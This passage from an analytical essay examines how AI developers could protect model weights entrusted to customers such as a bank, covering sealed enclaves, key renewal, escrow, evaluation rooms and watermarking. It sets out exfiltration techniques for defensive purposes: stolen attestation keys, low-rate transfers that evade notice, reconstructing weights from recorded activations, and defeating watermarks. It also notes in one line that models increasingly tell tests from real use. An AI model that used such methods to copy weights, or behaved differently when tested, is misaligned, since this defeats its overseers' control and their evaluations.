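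An attacker who steals a chip's attestation key could use it to obtain the model's weights. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from the chip or from someone who has taken the chip's key. The thief could therefore make an ordinary computer pass the broker's checks, receive the decryption key and save the weights to an ordinary disk. The weights would then be no better protected than those of any other leaked model.

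DVDs also put an encrypted file and the means of decrypting it in the customer's home. One maker of DVD software failed to hide its key properly, which made the decryption program DeCSS possible. The film industry could stop using that key for new discs, but discs already sold could still be decrypted with it. A sealed model is better protected, because its keys are in hardware and its weights never have to appear on a screen. But as with DVDs, a single failure at any site can make the content available to everyone.

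Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which date from 2021. The attack extracts the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. The computer security blog Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights themselves. Vendors can block some software attacks with updates, and a broker can refuse older chips, so software attacks are probably a less lasting problem than physical ones.

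#### Proving where a server is

An attestation doesn't show who has physical access to the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator could present a valid attestation while running the program on hardware it physically controls, where nothing prevents a physical attack. The proposed remedy is a second signed statement, in which the cloud company confirms that the machine belongs to it.

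That would suit a developer willing to serve its customers from a commercial data centre. It wouldn't help with a bank that insists on using its own building, though the developer could ask a trusted third party to run the server room there. Cirrascale's arrangement, which keeps the Gemini server in its own data centre, comes close to this.

#### Who is left to worry about

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims only to make attacks on an enclave uneconomic. That standard is reasonable for a database of customer records, but it is much harder to meet when a $1,000 device could expose weights that cost $200 million to develop. The attacker also needs skill and time alone with an opened server, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could pay for both.

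Even so, encryption greatly reduces the number of people who could steal the model. Any administrator, or any hacker who gets into the customer's network, might be able to steal an ordinary copy, but stealing an encrypted copy on up-to-date chips usually requires physical access to the server. Few enough people have that access for guards, cameras and locked cages to deal with them. *TEE Anchor* also makes the point that closely guarded data centres resist physical attacks better than other sites.

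An administrator at Los Alamos could apparently copy o3 without touching the hardware, while someone with a Gemini server in an unguarded room could work on the hardware undisturbed. Keeping a sealed copy in a guarded building is technically possible and would be safer than either arrangement. But it still wouldn't be enough for models that need RAND's top levels of security until chip makers sell processors that resist physical attacks.

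### Refusing a key across an air gap

Renewal gives the developer something it can't have with an ordinary copy, a way to make a model stop working on another party's machine. How quickly it works depends on the interval between renewals. If the program has to renew every *T* hours, and the developer decides at a random moment to refuse, then:

longest delay = *T*

average delay = *T* ÷ 2

A weekly renewal would let the model run for up to seven more days, or three and a half on average. A shorter interval gives the developer more control but makes the customer more dependent on the connection. With Google's 30-minute limit, a hospital using the connected version would lose Gemini during any internet outage longer than that.

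An air-gapped server can't contact an outside broker. Someone could carry the challenge and the reply across the gap on a memory stick, which is practical once a month but not twice an hour. Alternatively, the customer could keep a broker on site, protected by its own enclave. The developer could then make that broker refuse requests only by sending someone to the site or asking the customer to do it.

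The developer could also grant permission that expires on a fixed date unless the developer extends it. This requires a clock that the customer can't turn back, but a server normally gets the time from systems its owner controls. Siddique tells companies that use the manifest to connect it to a suitable time source, which is harder to find on an isolated network. Swapping the whole server, as Cirrascale offers, avoids the need for a clock but relies on the customer to hand over the old machine.

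Some customers would object to any of these methods, as the Pentagon would to a copy of Claude that Anthropic could switch off.

Refusing a key also doesn't protect weights that a thief has already decrypted. A thief who has only the encrypted file may keep it in case they later get the key or a breakthrough in codebreaking lets them decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such storage among the risks. Waiting makes more sense for someone who wants a dangerous capability than for a business rival.

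### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The size of a weights file gives the defender some protection that source code lacks. The time needed to send a file is:

time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

Sending a 1 TB file at 100 megabits a second, a plausible speed for an office's internet connection, takes about 22 hours. The 5 GB of code that hackers took from Mistral would take less than seven minutes, and the smallest version of the leaked Mistral model, at 25.5 GB, would take 34 minutes. Slow transfer therefore protects today's largest models much better than smaller ones. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that these largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters.

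Twenty-two hours of unusual traffic gives a security team a good chance to notice and cut the connection. But a patient thief could use only 1 per cent of the line's capacity, which would take about 93 days and look much more like normal activity. The speed of the theft also depends on the connection out of the building, and a thief might have a faster one. The network adapters in Google's certified server run at 100 gigabits a second, fast enough in principle to move a terabyte to another machine in the same building in 80 seconds.

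A defender can limit the speed of that connection because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. For example, a server that produces 1,000 tokens a second for all its users, at about 4 bytes each, needs to send only 4,000 bytes a second. At that limit, sending 1 TB would take nearly eight years, even if the thief used the whole connection and no user received an answer. A data centre with 100 such servers behind one exit would need a limit 100 times higher, which would cut the time to about a month. The thief could shorten it further by rounding the weights to fewer bits. The method therefore suits a bank with one server better than a large cloud service.

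None of this stops someone who can carry a drive out of the building. A fast portable drive can receive a terabyte in about 17 minutes, and each of the large drives in Google's server could hold 15 files that size. OpenAI took o3 to Los Alamos by hand. An air-gapped network has no outside connection to watch, so a drive is the obvious way to take the weights, and the file's size hardly matters.

Encryption helps if someone steals a drive, since the weights on it are useless without the key. Limits on outgoing traffic help when an intruder has no physical access but can read the weights from inside the enclave through a flaw in the approved program. A developer therefore has good reason to insist on both.

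### Answers that have to come out

Even if a model's weights are perfectly sealed, a customer can still use its outputs to train another model, which is called distillation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say a sealed system must include defences against extracting the model through its deployed version, but they spend only one sentence on this and don't propose a design.

The developer can at least limit what the approved program gives out. The program could return only the generated text, withhold the token probabilities that are so useful for training a student model, and cap the number of answers it produces each day. If the customer removed any of these restrictions, the program's measurement would change and the customer would lose the key.

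Watching for suspicious questions is harder because many customers want a model on their own premises so that the developer can't see what they ask. Confidential computing can hide a customer's questions from the developer, just as it hides the weights from the customer. The approved program could check for signs of distillation and report only a warning, but on an air-gapped network the customer would have to pass the warning on. A daily limit on questions requires no reporting, but a limit high enough for a large bank's ordinary work would also let the bank collect a great many training examples.

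## Which code-sharing practices work for weights

Suppose a bank wants to use a closed model to summarise loan files and draft letters to customers. It wants assurance that the model has no serious hidden faults, and it wants to keep operating if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws the model. It also wants to keep its customers' files private. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to secure the right to audit suppliers of critical technology services and to plan how they would manage without those suppliers.

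Giving the bank the weights would help with all three needs, but it would also create another copy that someone could leak. The practices software companies developed for source code might meet the same needs with fewer readable copies. A copy is readable if someone at the host could take it away and run it, so a sealed copy counts only if the hardware protecting it fails.

### Review on the owner's premises

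Supervised review lets outsiders check code for backdoors while the owner keeps every copy. For example, under a strict template order from the federal court in northern California, the owner puts the code on a computer with no network connection, in a secured room, and may watch the other side's experts to make sure they don't copy anything.

A reading room works for source code because experts can understand code by reading it and don't need their own copy to do so. Evaluators don't need their own copy of a model's weights either, but they can't understand weights by reading them. They have to run the model, prompt it and record its activations, so the room needs enough accelerators to run it. The room can still be on the developer's premises, and a terabyte of weights is too much for a visitor to memorise.

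Leading developers already allow some testing of this kind. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions the company's work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, on evaluating models before release. But developers still have a lot of say over who tests them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Credit-rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies they rate pay them. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That will probably produce more audits without making the auditors much more independent.

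The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would embed government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Two rival bills would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's one Republican sponsor, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office. The sponsors released their draft text on 2 December. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

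Evaluators who work inside a company can get to know its records and staff in a way that someone visiting a laboratory for a week can't, but they may also become too friendly with their hosts. US regulators have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and in 2009 a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors deferred too much to the bankers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Act already lets the Commission request access to a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check that the developer is complying with the law when other information is insufficient. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

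The article mentions APIs and source code but not weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds weights, the machines that host the model, and permission to alter the model's internal state while it runs. The European Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The regulation's access rules don't require a copy of the weights to leave the developer's premises. The Commission sets the conditions in each case, so its evaluators could work on the developer's machines.

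The regulation also covers the independence of outside experts. Before appointing one, the Commission has to consider the expert's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months and assess how well the expert protects confidential information. The developer can object.

In a reading room the owner watches the visitor, but the Commission may order a developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This is reasonable because a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to pass the test, and some questions, such as those about weapons, may be secret. But the same logs could be the best evidence if someone copied the weights during the evaluation. The Commission can order only what the evaluation requires, so a developer could reasonably ask to keep records of how much data leaves the laboratory while deleting records of prompts and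 answers.

Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. Reviewers of source code don't have this problem, because the code stays the same whoever reads it. Even full access to the weights can't rule out hidden behaviour.

Despite these limits, review at the developer's site could give the bank much of the assurance it wants without creating new copies of the weights. Government evaluators would look mainly for dangers to the public, so the bank would need its own evaluator, perhaps sharing the cost with other banks. The evaluator could test whether the model treats loan applicants differently by ethnicity, or obeys instructions a fraudster has hidden in a document. She should use invented loan files, since the developer might see real ones. She should also record the hash of the weights she tested, so the bank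 can later check that it is running the same version.

### Limits on printing and copying

Reviewers of source code sometimes need to take an excerpt with them, for example to show a judge the lines that infringe a patent. The California template lets them request paper copies of limited portions for court filings, but not as a substitute for reading the code on the secured computer. The limit works because a few pages of code can serve as evidence without being enough to build the product.

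The EU applies similar rules to the files in its AI cases. A developer facing a fine may send lawyers and technical experts to read confidential documents, and the Commission can require them to do so at its premises. The developer has to name these people in advance, and they can't be its employees. Until three years after the investigation ends, an expert who joins the developer or one of its competitors has to tell the Commission. Rules like these would suit the text that accompanies a model, such as training code, test reports and records of where the data came from.

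Rules that let reviewers take away a few pages of source code don't suit weights. A page of weights would prove nothing to a reviewer, so none would ask for one. It would also be of little use to a thief, who needs most of the file but not all of it. In 2024 Andrey Gromov and colleagues found that they could remove up to half the layers of some open-weight models, then do a little retraining, before scores on question-answering tests fell sharply. A rule that let visitors take away 1 per cent of a model's weights each time would therefore fail long before the hundredth visit.

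An evaluator is more likely to want a record of the model's activations. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, each of the 80 layers passes on 8,192 numbers for every token. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, saving them all takes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 million bytes per token

A record covering 100,000 tokens would take up about 131 GB, almost as much as the 140 GB of weights. A guard who checks only file size couldn't tell the evaluator's data from a stolen model.

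Detailed activations can also give away the weights. Much of a model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a table of weights *W*:

*y* = *Wx*

Someone who records *x* and *y* for enough different tokens can solve for *W* with ordinary algebra. If *x* has 8,192 entries, about 8,192 suitable tokens are enough in principle, although rounding would make the answer approximate.

The evaluator should therefore analyse activations inside the laboratory and take out only scores, charts and short examples that someone has checked. Statistics offices already do this for researchers who use confidential records. The checker should be independent of the developer, so that the developer doesn't learn what the evaluator tested. The bank needs only the evaluator's findings, so these limits would not inconvenience it.

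### Contracts and deletion duties

When a software company gives a partner its source code, the contract limits what the partner can do with it and usually requires the partner to delete it when the contract ends. This works because the owner knows who has the copy and can sue them. Such contracts also work for entrusted weights as long as the weights stay with the party that signed.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) show how broadly standard software terms might apply. They include a section on "Licensed Materials", which customers download and install on their own systems. These materials can be source code, object code (machine code), "data, and/or other works". OpenAI added the section on 2 June 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Licensed Materials Termination and Deletion Obligation*.

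Weights are data, so this wording could include them, but the rest of the section suggests that OpenAI wrote it for ordinary software. The section doesn't mention models or weights, and it allows customers to use the materials only with OpenAI's services or to connect to them. That restriction fits a coding tool much better than a model running by itself in a bank. The section is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has standard terms for entrusting weights to customers. An agreement with a customer such as Los Alamos presumably has its own terms.

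If OpenAI did give the bank weights under this section, some of the terms would be useful. The bank couldn't pass on the materials or modify them, which would rule out fine-tuning, and it would have to delete every copy when the agreement ended. But the section doesn't limit how many copies the bank may make on its own systems or require proof that they have been deleted. A contract written for weights should do both, and require the bank to report a suspected leak immediately.

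The section is also bad for continuity, because OpenAI can end the licence with written notice, leaving the bank with a working model that it would have no right to use. Hosted customers have a different problem, because OpenAI's services agreement lets it update the service periodically. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, the customer has five business days to choose to leave on 30 days' notice, but the clause gives it no right to keep the old version.

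Backups make it hard to delete every copy. ConductAtlas advises customers to check whether their backup systems might keep copies of the materials. The bank could avoid this problem by storing weights only in encrypted form. Every backup would then be encrypted too, and destroying the key would make them all unreadable. Destroying the key wouldn't affect a copy that somebody had made while the weights were decrypted.

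Contracts may also fail to cover the losses from a leak. Software contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees. A bank that pays $2 million a year could owe at most $2 million for leaking a model that cost $200 million to develop, unless the parties agreed on a higher cap for leaks. The contract also does little for others harmed by the leak, such as victims of fraud committed with the model.

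### Escrow

Source code escrow protects a customer whose vendor fails, because source code is what programmers need to repair and extend a program.

A deposit of weights would let the bank keep running the existing model but not build the next one. The deposit would be useful only if it included the inference code and its settings, and if the bank had a plan for renting hardware at short notice. Escrow agents often test a source code deposit by building the program from it. To test a deposit of weights, the agent would have to run the model, which would require expensive hardware and someone with access to the readable file.

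Such a deposit mostly gives the bank time. Even without updates, the bank can keep using the model to summarise loan files for a year while it looks for another supplier. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so the bank could instead keep an open-weight model tested and ready. That model might do the work somewhat worse, and the bank would have to adjust its instructions. But this adds no copies of the closed model, and nobody can take the open one away. For a routine job like this, an open-weight backup is probably better insurance than escrow.

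Some customers do need the closed model itself, but each additional copy raises the chance of theft. If each copy has a 2 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the illustrative figure used earlier, giving 20 banks a copy each creates a 33 per cent chance of at least one theft a year. If each bank also uses a separate escrow agent, there are 40 copies and the chance rises to about 55 per cent.

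But escrow can also reduce the number of copies. If the 20 banks used the model through an API, and one agent held a single deposit for all of them, the chance of theft would be 2 per cent. Even if that agent were five times as likely to have its copy stolen because it attracted more thieves, the chance would be 10 per cent. Escrow is therefore a good choice for customers who want a copy only in case the developer fails.

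#### Depositing the power to unlock

The program that runs a sealed copy has to keep renewing its permission from the developer's key service. If the developer goes bankrupt and that service shuts down, the bank's model stops working even though the bank still has the file.

The solution is to give the escrow agent the power to renew access to the key, rather than a copy of the weights. The agent could run a standby key service and switch it on if the developer fails. The service would still release the key only to the approved program, so the weights would stay sealed. Escrow agents do something similar for cloud software by holding the passwords needed to keep a customer's service running.

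A developer may not want any single agent to be able to unlock the model. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented in 1979, avoids this. The developer writes the key as a number *s*, picks a random number *a*, and gives three parties one share each:

*s* + *a*, *s* + 2*a*, *s* + 3*a*

Someone with one share can't work out *s*, because *a* could be anything. Any two shares are enough. With the first two, for example:

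2(*s* + *a*) − (*s* + 2*a*) = *s*

Real systems do the same sums using remainders after division by a large prime number, so that a share reveals nothing about the key, not even its size. The developer could keep one share and give the others to two agents, who could together restore the service if the developer went bankrupt. The agents would have to combine their shares inside protected hardware, because anyone who combined them on an ordinary computer could keep the key.

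The approved program also needs an escrow arrangement, and ordinary software escrow works well for it. The program is normal software that contains no secrets, so programmers could fix a security flaw after the developer had gone. But the fixed program would have a different hash, so the standby service would reject it unless the agents had authority to approve the change.

The parties also have to agree on when the agents may act. Bankruptcy is easy enough to define, but it is harder to decide what should happen if the developer withdraws a model because it has found a serious danger. The bank would want to keep its service, while the developer would want to stop every copy. A bank with an open-weight model ready to switch to can more easily accept a contract that lets the developer stop every copy.

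### Vetting, logs and watermarks

Owners of source code limit access to named people and record who has seen what. This practice works at least as well for weights, because the bank's loan officers can use the model without handling the file. The bank has to vet only the administrators who could copy the file or, if its copy is sealed, the people who can physically reach the server.

Logs can show which administrator opened the file and whether an unusual amount of data left the building. An administrator may be able to erase logs kept on the same machine, so the bank should send them to a separate system that someone else runs.

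Good logs may also become necessary for legal reasons. One of the rival US bills, the FRONTIER Act, counted unauthorised access to a leading model's weights, or their modification or theft, as a "critical safety incident" in its July text (Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Incident reports would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to a summary from Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The summary's definition of a critical incident doesn't include the theft of source code. Trahan has since revised the bill.

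An owner can watermark source code by giving each recipient slightly different spacing or variable names, but a thief can remove these differences by reformatting the code and renaming variables. Weights have much more room for a hidden mark, because tiny changes to billions of numbers barely affect the model.

One method gives each customer a secret list *s* of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each marked weight *w*. The developer changes each of these weights by a tiny amount *ε*:

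marked weight = *w* + *εs*

If a copy leaks, the developer subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones, multiplies each difference by the matching entry in a customer's secret list, and averages the products. The result is close to *ε* for the customer whose copy leaked and close to zero for everyone else. Rounding or retraining adds errors, but these mostly cancel out if they are unrelated to the list. With a billion marked weights and errors typically 100 times as large as *ε*, the average would be off by about 0.003*ε*.

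A thief can still defeat the mark. Dishonest employees at two customers could compare their copies and alter the weights that differ, and a model distilled from the original's answers wouldn't carry the mark. The mark also identifies only the copy, so if six administrators at the bank could reach the same file, the developer would need the bank's logs to narrow down the suspects.

Marking also complicates the bank's assurance, because each marked copy has its own hash and none matches the version that the evaluator tested. She would have to compare each marked copy with that version, confirm that the differences are tiny, and record the new hash. Small changes can also hide a backdoor, so it would be safer for her to repeat at least some tests on the bank's copy.

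Tracing is useful mainly for deterring people who expect to be caught, such as an employee tempted to share a file with friends. It has little effect on a foreign spy or on a hacker who uses someone else's account. It also can't undo a leak, as Mistral found in 2024.

### An arrangement for the bank

The simplest solution is to put an ordinary copy of the weights on the bank's own server. The developer then sees no loan files, the model keeps running if the developer fails, and the bank can check the hash itself. The drawback is that every bank that does this has a readable copy of the weights. The table compares this with other ways to meet the bank's needs.

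| Arrangement | Assurance | Continuity | Privacy | Readable copies outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Outside tests, but the developer could change the model later | Ends if the developer withdraws the model | Depends on the developer's promises | None |
| API access, with weights in escrow | The same | A fixed version, once the bank has hardware | The same until the deposit is released | One, shared by all customers |
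| Ordinary copy at the bank | Outside tests and a hash the bank can check | Good, if the licence allows it | Good | One for each bank |
| Sealed copy, with a standby key service | Outside tests and a hash in the signed manifest | Good, if the agents keep renewing permission | Good, if the approved program sends nothing out | None, unless the hardware fails |

In theory, the sealed copy is the best choice, and API access with an open-weight model in reserve is a close second. The choice between them depends mainly on privacy. If the bank can accept the developer's promise not to keep or read its files, API access is cheaper and much simpler. Otherwise, the bank needs the sealed copy.

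Even then, the bank could keep the sealed copy in a commercial data centre, whose staff have less reason to attack the chips than the bank's own staff do. If the bank insists on using its own building, the developer could supply an older model.
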